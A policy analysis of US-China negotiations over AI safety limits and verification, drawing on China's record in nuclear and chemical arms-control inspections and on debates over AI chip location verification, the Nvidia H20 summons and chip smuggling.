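The most common of the five objections is that American safety proposals are really meant to hold China back. This is largely true of Amodei's essay, but the Global Times was wrong to call the agenda hidden, because Amodei said openly that he wanted to slow China's progress.

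The charge of containment fits the US government's own AI proposal less well, because the proposed incident channel would restrict nobody. The official American answer to the charge, as the US trade representative implied in September, is that safety and chips are separate subjects.

Chinese officials have reason to doubt that AI safety can be kept separate from competition over AI. Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked: if the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

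Amodei's defenders could answer that the American lead makes a slowdown possible, since no American company will slow down if a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic goes further in a policy paper on the competition in 2028, arguing that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. This gives Beijing no reason to accept a permanent disadvantage, though it may well reassure Americans.

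### Would a common limit freeze the American lead?

Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Whether a deal would do that depends on what it limits.

If American companies are two points ahead on a scale of AI capability, and companies in both countries gain four points a year, the Chinese companies are six months behind. An agreed ceiling on capability would erase that lead, because the Americans would reach it first and have to wait while the Chinese caught up. An agreed speed limit of one point a year would keep the gap at two points but lengthen it to two years, the time Chinese companies would then need to reach today's American level. Amodei's idea of pacing is closer to a speed limit than to a ceiling, which makes it harder to negotiate.

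A cap on computing power would affect the two countries differently because they start so far apart. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. If an agreement capped every site at the present capacity of Colossus 2, Huawei could expand Horinger about fourteenfold before reaching the cap. If the cap were set at Horinger's capacity, SpaceX would have to switch off more than nine-tenths of Colossus 2, and it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to that.

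A cap at the higher level would leave China plenty of room to grow, but China would need more chips to do so. Epoch AI finds that China has abundant energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips are less energy-efficient. So if American export controls stayed in place alongside a high cap, the controls would do more than the cap to preserve the American lead.

The Epoch figure compares two sites and exaggerates the gap between the two countries. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. IFP estimates the ratio at about ten to one. The gap between the two countries' models is smaller still. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) describes the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as the leading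 American ones.

The Chinese objection therefore holds for a common speed limit, and for any limit that leaves the chip controls in place. A ceiling combined with access to chips would help China catch up, so the objection does not hold in that case. No American official has publicly offered that combination.

American and other Western writers disagree about whether restricting China's supply of chips helps or hinders a deal. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to threaten to throttle trade to bring China to an agreement. Sinha cites a model of the AI race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the trailing country keeps racing until it believes that a catastrophe would do it more harm. Cutting its chip supply does not change that belief, so on this view evidence about dangerous incidents would persuade Beijing better than an embargo. Chan's account of Chinese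 thinking supports the second view, at least for now. He writes that Chinese companies and policymakers expect runaway AI self-improvement to be a long way off, so they see little reason to slow down.

### Double standards

Chinese officials accuse the United States of condemning practices that its own companies use. The commerce ministry cited distillation, since American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models too. The American side replies that the cases differ because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, while Anthropic says that Alibaba reached Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

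Yuyuantantian's objection about audits is harder to answer. Federal testing of AI models is voluntary for American companies. Chan writes that developers in China must register most new public-facing models with the government and put them through a series of tests before release. An American negotiator who asked for audits of Chinese companies would be asking for something that US law does not require of American ones.

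But the Chinese tests mainly cover other things, such as political content and the social effects of chatbots. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety evaluation results with a release in the past year. Washington can also cite some progress in the United States. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. These steps are still voluntary, so they would not satisfy Yuyuantantian's demand for rules.

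The United States and China each restrict access to AI models and accuse the other of doing the same. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials deciding who may use the most advanced American models. MacCarthy also notes that China has not approved any American models for domestic use, has told users to uninstall Anthropic's, and is moving towards keeping its own most capable models closed.

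The complaint about double standards is the easiest of the five to address in a verification agreement, because the two governments could give each other the same inspection rights. It is unclear whether the United States would accept this.

### The right to develop

Chinese officials present AI as a means of development that every country is entitled to. The commerce ministry says that distillation helps developing countries close the gap with richer ones, and that American pressure would give a few companies exclusive control of resources that should be open to all. Sinha, writing from India, which he ranks third in the AI race, similarly argues that every measure to slow China also slows everyone else.

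The United States replies that the controls cover advanced chips and the machines that make them, and that the most capable models have military uses. This is reasonable, but the objection still has some force against export controls, because a chip that can train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software and the controls can't separate the two uses.

This objection is weaker against a mutual limit on the largest training runs. Chan writes that Chinese policymakers are focusing on AI adoption across the economy and on reliable supply chains. A limit on a handful of frontier projects would affect almost none of that. Inspections might still cause problems if they delayed work or exposed trade secrets, and China could then cite the UN's 1988 verification principles.

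### Who writes the rules

The sovereignty objections in these statements are mostly about who writes the rules. Yuyuantantian accused the United States of trying to turn safety boundaries it had drawn itself into "the default rules for the entire world". It said China would have to accept an order "partly defined by American companies".

Amodei's plan is open to this complaint. He heads an American company, and if governments followed his steps in order, democratic countries would already have settled the standards by the time China came in at the third step. Some American critics agree with part of the objection. Shultz thinks the founder of a technology company should not make diplomatic recommendations on behalf of the United States.

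The best American answer is that no treaty can bind China without its consent. Amodei also allowed for his steps to happen in a different order, and the matching September texts are a modest example of joint drafting. Negotiating the rules together from the start would solve the problem if it were only about authorship.

Chinese officials hardly mention sovereignty in the stricter sense in their 2026 statements, meaning control over who enters Chinese territory and what they see there. It would become the central question as soon as anyone proposed on-site inspection, and joint drafting would not settle it.

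### The preference for the United Nations

Beijing would like much of AI governance to happen in bodies where it has broad support, partly because the United States could not set the terms there alone. Thorbecke writes that China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two UN initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

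However, China has not made UN involvement a condition for dealing with Washington. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel as bilateral arrangements, and its commerce ministry spoke approvingly of the dialogue even while threatening countermeasures. A UN body might make inspectors easier for China to accept, but it would also need access to American laboratories, which the Trump administration has shown no interest in granting.

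## How did China treat inspection in earlier arms control talks?

China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants and has signed a treaty that would let them search a suspected nuclear test site. But it has refused to negotiate over the size of its nuclear arsenal. In the test ban talks, Chinese negotiators argued more about who could order an inspection, what evidence it would require, and what else the inspectors might learn than about whether foreigners could inspect at all. American officials have often had similar worries about inspections of their own sites.

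### The nuclear test ban, 1994-96

The best evidence of how China bargains over inspections comes from the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The talks ran from January 1994 to August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, describes the talks as the first important multilateral disarmament negotiation in which China took part from beginning to end.

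The treaty's verification system consists mainly of a worldwide sensor network and on-site inspections. The sensors detect tremors and sound waves from explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. If something looks suspicious, inspectors can go to the site and, with further permission, drill. China accepted both parts in principle but disputed the details.

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the nuclear test ban negotiations by a researcher who followed them in Geneva, describes China's arguments about the sensors. China wanted the network to include internationally funded satellites, which most delegations thought far too expensive. The satellites would have given China some of the evidence that otherwise only states with advanced satellites of their own could collect. China eventually dropped the idea, and also gave up its objection to sensors for certain radioactive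 gases. When Russia asked for extra stations near the nuclear powers' test sites, China replied that its own site, Lop Nor, was already monitored more closely than the global average. The negotiators solved this by moving a planned station in Kazakhstan nearer to the Chinese border, which did not require China's explicit agreement.

### Inspections based on foreign intelligence

The hardest arguments were about on-site inspections, especially what evidence could justify one. The United States wanted to use any information it had, including information from its intelligence agencies. In September 1995 China said it would not accept inspections triggered by national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote methods).

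China argued that such methods were "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and that only a few states had them. Johnson adds that both China and Pakistan claimed to have been victims of false American intelligence. The best-known Chinese case was the *Yinhe*, a freighter that the United States said in 1993 was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The search cleared China, but it also gave Chinese diplomats an example of an inspection prompted by a false accusation.

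China had softened its position by June 1996. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, told the conference that inspection requests should be based mainly on data from the treaty's own sensors, according to the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996). He said national technical means might supplement this if the data were technical, reliable, verifiable and lawfully obtained. But he was still "categorically against" inspections triggered by intelligence from informants or spies, and he said any inspection should be a last resort.

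The final treaty is close to that position. According to the Arms Control Association, a state can base its request on the sensor network or on information from national technical means, provided it obtained that information consistently with international law. The negotiators understood this to exclude espionage. Like China, Russia opposed the use of intercepted communications and human sources.

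### Thirty votes out of 51

The treaty created an Executive Council of 51 states to decide on inspection requests. Under what negotiators called a "red light" rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, it goes ahead only if enough members vote for it.

China wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the council. The United States preferred easier and faster inspections, and said it could accept a draft by the Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, that required a simple majority. Sha replied that starting an inspection was a matter of substance, not procedure, and that China could not sign the treaty unless the rule changed.

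The chair's draft required a simple majority of the 51 members, or 26 votes, to approve an inspection, while China proposed two-thirds, or 34. The two governments settled on 30, halfway between. Since an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, 22 members can now block an inspection by withholding their support, compared with 18 under the Chinese proposal and 26 under the chair's draft.

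China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the council. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, so under the 30-vote rule an American request needs at least 20 more votes from other regions. The rule makes it hard for Washington to get an inspection approved for purely political reasons. According to Johnson, the American ambassador did not find China's fear credible, but he gave way because India was already abandoning the treaty and he did not want China to follow. The rule was the only substantive change to Ramaker's final draft.

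China was less successful on timing. It had proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation, followed by up to three weeks to consider a request and prepare for the visit. China's own experts had pointed out that xenon-133, a radioactive gas that would help identify a nuclear explosion, disappears after two weeks. Under the Chinese timetable, inspectors might have arrived too late to find it. The treaty requires inspectors to reach the site within a week of the request.

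Israel also wanted a two-thirds vote, along with ten days of compulsory consultation and the right to keep inspectors out of sensitive facilities. It feared that hostile neighbours would use the treaty to get into its nuclear site at Dimona. Israel is a close American ally, so hostility to the United States can't fully explain positions like China's. States with nuclear secrets and many potential accusers have their own reasons to want inspections to be rare.

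### An inspection right that nobody can use

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that only the United States signed before China. Neither country has ratified the treaty. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the treaty has been before China's legislature for more than two decades.

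The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not done so, according to a 6 February statement from the treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2026). Until they do, nobody can request an on-site inspection, so the 30-vote compromise has never been tested.

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is already running, and 307 of its 337 planned facilities have been certified as meeting the treaty's standards. China has been slower than most countries to get its facilities certified. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists 12 in China, of which six are certified, four are installed but uncertified, one is under construction and one is planned. The station at Lanzhou was the first of these to be certified, in December 2016, 20 years after China signed the treaty.

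In a 2020 compliance report quoted in The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the US State Department also accused China of frequently blocking the flow of data from its stations. But the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, credited China with actively advancing certification, in a post reported in Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). Floyd has a reason to be encouraging because he needs Chinese cooperation to finish the network, but the six certified stations support his statement.

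A dispute in 2026 showed how much the lack of inspections matters. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that Washington also believed China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, denied the accusation five days later. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), he cited Floyd's statement that the sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added in a second statement that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day in question. The network can reliably identify explosions only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events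 were far smaller. The data were not enough to establish their cause.

So the sensors neither confirmed the American accusation nor cleared China, as Li had implied. Inspectors might have settled the matter, because an underground nuclear explosion can leave a cavity and radioactivity that last much longer than xenon. Both governments had helped write the rules for such inspections but then failed to bring the treaty into force.

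### Chemical weapons inspections

China's record on inspection is strongest for chemical weapons. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. Since then, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times, mostly to check China's declarations about ordinary chemical plants.

The convention also allows "challenge inspections", in which one member demands a short-notice inspection of any site in another. The organisation's council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority. This "red light" rule is much tougher on the inspected state than the "green light" rule that China called unacceptable in the test ban talks three years later, under which an inspection needed the approval of a simple majority.

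China's acceptance of that rule suggests that it doesn't reject intrusive inspection on principle. But the convention allows "managed access", under which the host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how China would treat one at a military base.

China also stood to gain from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy, under international supervision, the large numbers of chemical weapons its army left in China at the end of the Second World War. An AI agreement might not offer China such a specific benefit.

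### The Additional Protocol

China's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is weaker evidence. After inspectors discovered in 1991 how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives it more information and wider access. China signed its version in 1998 and in 2002 became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring one into force.

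In countries without nuclear weapons, the protocol helps inspectors search for secret bomb programmes. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such programme to hide, so each chose which parts to accept. China's version mainly requires it to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons. This helps the agency detect cheating elsewhere but does not open China's weapons complex to inspectors.

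### Refusing to negotiate over nuclear numbers

The first Trump administration wanted China to join the United States and Russia in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. China refused throughout 2019 and 2020. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American side put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph of them. Fu Cong, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said the next month that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. The United States then had more than ten times as many warheads as China.

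China objected to the limits themselves, and the talks never reached the question of verification. Equal limits would either have let China build up to the American level, which Washington did not want, or required the United States to make enormous cuts. Unequal limits would have written China's inferiority into a treaty.

China's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), still says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions" first. In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, a Chinese disarmament ambassador adds that these cuts should be verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, to create the conditions for other countries to join. China therefore favours verifying American and Russian reductions, but would face verification itself only at a later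 stage, which it has not defined.

China and the United States held arms control talks in November 2023, their first in almost five years. China suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, not to reject inspections or answer any proposal under discussion. The suspension shows that Beijing is willing to cut off arms control talks over an unrelated dispute, which would be a serious problem for any AI agreement whose verification depended on regular meetings.

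China also reports on its own conduct, which is a form of transparency rather than verification. By November 2025, when the white paper appeared, it had submitted six national reports on how it was carrying out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it prepared another for the treaty's review conference in April 2026. According to the white paper, China has used such documents to explain its nuclear policy, strategy and force development.

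### The November 2026 declaration

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation in a short declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Its nuclear clause, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia published almost the same text of the declaration, with the leaders listed in a different order. That makes it a firmer commitment than a remark to the press. But Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that the leaders gave no timeline for the dialogue and did not mention reducing their arsenals. The declaration does not mention verification either. It still shows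 some movement by China, which refused to join three-way talks in 2020.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three could start by agreeing to notify each other before missile launches. China already has such an agreement with Russia. It also warned the United States and other countries before its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but it has rejected calls to commit to any new notification agreement. Beijing seems to find notification useful but dislike being obliged to provide it. The incident channel for AI could develop the same way, with China sending warnings when it chooses to.

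The same analysis raises the possibility of a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, the figure in the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. China would probably stay below that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has. A limit well above China's present forces would avoid the problem of inferiority, much as a high cap on computing power might in AI.

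### Why a smaller nuclear force relies on secrecy

Chinese officials have a military reason to keep their nuclear forces hidden. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back afterwards, so its deterrent depends on how many of its weapons would survive. If an attacker could find and destroy 90% of an opponent's missiles, a country with 1,000 would have 100 left, while a country with 100 would have ten, and missile defences might stop several of those. The smaller country can build more missiles or make the ones it has harder to find.

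Inspections could undermine the second option. An inspector who confirms that a base holds its declared 12 missiles also learns where they are. Disclosing its total does little harm to the United States, which keeps many of its warheads on submarines, but an exact count of China's missiles and their bases could help an enemy plan a first strike.

This is why Chinese officials offer openness about intentions instead. The white paper says that transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and that it is currently most useful when it concerns "intentions and policies". It describes China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical transparency measure.

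American officials have never been very satisfied with Chinese assurances about intentions, because a government can change its intentions quickly and inspectors cannot check them. China answers that its policy has been the same since 1964, while Washington has withdrawn from several arms control treaties. Both points are fair, but only capabilities can be verified in the sense used here, so an arrangement based on Chinese assurances about intentions would give the United States nothing to check.

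The case for secrecy is also getting weaker. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found hundreds of new missile silos under construction in China's western deserts, so China can no longer count on hiding that part of its force. The Pentagon expects the force to grow to about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, Ozimek reports. With that many, China would have less reason to fear that an accurate count would leave it defenceless, though its mobile missiles and submarines still depend on their locations staying secret.

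### What the United States has refused

American governments have also turned down inspections, sometimes after proposing them. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty with "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union had always resisted such intrusive inspections, and Johnson reports that some observers think Washington never expected it to agree. When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he would accept them, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. After a long internal fight, Washington proposed a much weaker procedure in July 1991. Most American allies disliked it, but China gave it guarded approval, as did India, Iran and Pakistan.

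The final convention was stricter than that proposal, but Congress then added exceptions for the United States. The 1998 law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. The American version of the Additional Protocol, which came into force in 2009, also lets the United States keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance.

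The United States made the clearest refusal, over biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system of inspections, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one. It would have included declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, after the chair had completed a draft, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States would not support it. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

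China also had reservations about the draft, but the American refusal ended the negotiation before China had to decide whether to accept it. China has since called for talks on a verification protocol to resume, which carries little risk for it while the United States remains opposed. If American officials asked to inspect Chinese AI laboratories, Chinese officials would probably cite the American refusal in 2001.

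### The trade-off between transparency and security

American and Chinese objections to inspection are similar enough that political scientists have tried to explain both with a single theory. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control so often fails, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. The problem is that those inspectors would also learn things unrelated to compliance.

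In their mathematical model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency:** the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough that cheating does not pay. Call the minimum level of monitoring *t*-min.
- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. Call the maximum safe level *t*-max.

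A deal with inspections is possible only if *t*-min is no higher than *t*-max. Suppose the United States would trust a limit on Chinese missiles only if inspections gave it an 80% chance of catching a violation (*t*-min), but inspections that gave it more than a 60% chance (*t*-max) would reveal too much about where the missiles were. No level of inspection would then suit both countries. If satellites alone could provide the 80% chance, the two countries would not need inspections.

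An agreement needs more monitoring when cheating would be quick and would bring a large advantage. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one hidden weapon matters much less. States can accept less monitoring when the inspectors would be close to other secrets.

The evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how weak its defences were. In the 1990s Iraq had given up its weapons programmes but still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces, because their visits could help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections of intermediate-range missiles only after they had limited the inspectors' access.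 American inspectors at Votkinsk used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones, instead of going anywhere they liked.

None of these cases involves China, but the theory fits parts of the Chinese record well. China admits inspectors to civilian chemical plants, which contain few military secrets. It agreed to host several seismic stations, which reveal little except explosions and earthquakes. It resists detailed inspections of nuclear forces, which would expose what a smaller power most needs to hide. The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol may fit the theory best, since Mahley complained that inspectors would both detect too little and learn too much.

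The theory is less helpful on the test ban because Coe and Vaynman treat monitoring mainly as a question of how much access to give. For China, the right to start an inspection mattered at least as much. The 30-vote rule affected how easily China's rivals could send inspectors, but not what inspectors could see once they arrived. The model also leaves out the embarrassment of a public accusation, which the *Yinhe* case suggests was important to Chinese diplomats.

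The model explains even less about China's refusal to discuss nuclear numbers. Satellites can count missile silos, so under the model, a limit on silos would be possible without inspectors, as in the early American-Soviet agreements. China refused to negotiate because the arsenals were so unequal, and it suspended the 2024 talks because of Taiwan, so better sensors would not have solved either problem.

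Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying, though what happened in Iraq gives China good reason to distrust one. They also expect monitoring to be hardest where a banned activity looks like a civilian one and takes place near other secrets. Banned AI work would look civilian almost everywhere, and it would take place near other secrets wherever a company's data centre also does military work.

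## Why does China object to chips that report their location?

Location verification has provoked the clearest action a Chinese agency has taken against a proposed AI verification technology, although by Coe and Vaynman's logic it should be one of the easier AI checks for China to accept. A chip that reports only which country it is in reveals little else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and cited American calls for tracking features. Those calls came from legislators who wanted to enforce US export controls on China, an aim that explains much, but not all, of the Chinese reaction.

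### How a chip shows where it is

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip. Its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. IAPS prefers to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in the chip.
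2. A "landmark", which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and uses the delay to work out how far away the chip could be.

The last step relies on the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a message takes *T* milliseconds to travel one way, the chip can be at most *D* = 200 × *T* kilometres from the landmark.

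In an IAPS example that uses real network delays, a message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka. The chip is therefore within 933 kilometres of the landmark and cannot plausibly be in China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the message would take 24.24 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres, an area that includes much of China as well as all of Japan.

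The slow reply does not prove that the chip is in Shanghai, because a chip in Tokyo on a bad connection could produce the same delay. Internet traffic also often takes long detours. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. A regulator can therefore clear a chip that replies quickly, but has only a reason to investigate one that replies slowly.

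Someone determined to cheat could also make a distant chip look close by sending its signals by radio or laser, which can travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than the formula allows. A cautious regulator could use that speed in the formula, but the limit for the Tokyo chip would then grow to about 1,400 kilometres, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS suspects that this stricter test might fail to clear chips that are where they should be more than half the time.

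The chip's key is another weak point. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key and let a device in Tokyo answer in the chip's place. They propose instead identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, a method that has worked in small tests.

The method has limits even when nobody cheats. Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that a chip cannot respond to a location check while it is in a shipping crate or a warehouse. The check also does not show who is using a chip or what they are computing.

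### Locating a chip, watching it and switching it off

Chinese statements tend to mention tracking together with remote shutdown, but these are separate functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes a chip whose location an outside authority can check from one that determines its own location and restricts its own operation in a forbidden country. *5G CATS* (2026) is a design of the second kind, with an added component that can act against a chip outside its authorised region.

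In December 2025, Nvidia introduced monitoring software that estimates where chips are and records how heavily they are used, including their memory bandwidth and power draw. The software cannot disable the chips, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. These usage records reveal more about a company's work than its chips' location does, and they are closer to what chip-based checks on training runs would need.

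American advocates have not always kept location verification separate from remote control either. IAPS says its scheme would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because it only lets owners prove claims about where their chips are. But the same study suggests that regulators might later remotely lock or slow down chips found in the wrong place. A Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that location verification was a step towards disabling chips remotely.

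### The Nvidia summons

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration had recently blocked H20 sales and then allowed them again.

The agency asked Nvidia to "explain the backdoor security risks" of the chip and submit supporting documents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The agency said it was protecting Chinese users' network and data security under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

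The agency said it was suspicious partly because American legislators had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, in the translation by Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature". The state broadcaster's English service, CGTN (2025), linked the summons to a bill that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips.

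Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported. In a longer post that followed, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that hackers could exploit any built-in off switch. It accepted monitoring software as long as customers knew about it and consented.

The agency had a stronger case on tracking than on shutdown. Researchers have run a rudimentary location check on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's own location software appeared less than five months after the summons. But a legislator wanting to add a feature does not show that the H20 already had it, and neither of the agency's grounds showed that anyone could shut the chip down.

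The summons was also a domestic security inquiry into a foreign product. Washington had not offered China an agreement for both countries to report their chips' locations, so the agency was not rejecting one.

### What happened to the chips

The Chinese government then told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s but halted production, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

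The United States later allowed sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful. In January 2026, the week Washington formally cleared the chip, Chinese customs told shipping agents that it could not enter the country. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s and that officials gave no reason for the block.

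China eased its import restrictions slightly in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, though most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, but the stockpile suggests the Chinese government was holding back imports its companies wanted. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

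Backdoors were probably not Beijing's only worry. If Chinese officials had been convinced that Nvidia chips were spying devices, they would probably not have let the country's largest internet companies install tens of thousands of them. Rationing makes more sense as a way to limit dependence on American suppliers and leave room for Chinese ones. The two motives can support each other, since depending on foreign chips is riskier if a rival government might be able to locate or disable them.

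### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

American legislators want location verification because many controlled chips reach China illegally. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a think tank estimate that 100,000 were smuggled there in a single year, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to Gulf News' *Beijing hits back at Washington's chip export restrictions amid growing AI rivalry*.

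In the best-documented example of how inspections can fail, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. A company in Southeast Asia had allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent about $510 million worth to China within a few weeks in 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald write that the accused allegedly deceived inspectors by replacing the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and by having one of the accused pose as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

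A location check would probably have exposed the replicas, because an empty box cannot sign a challenge. For AI agreements too, a visit by inspectors is not always stronger evidence than a remote check. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective but class only inspections as invasive. They recommend using location checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

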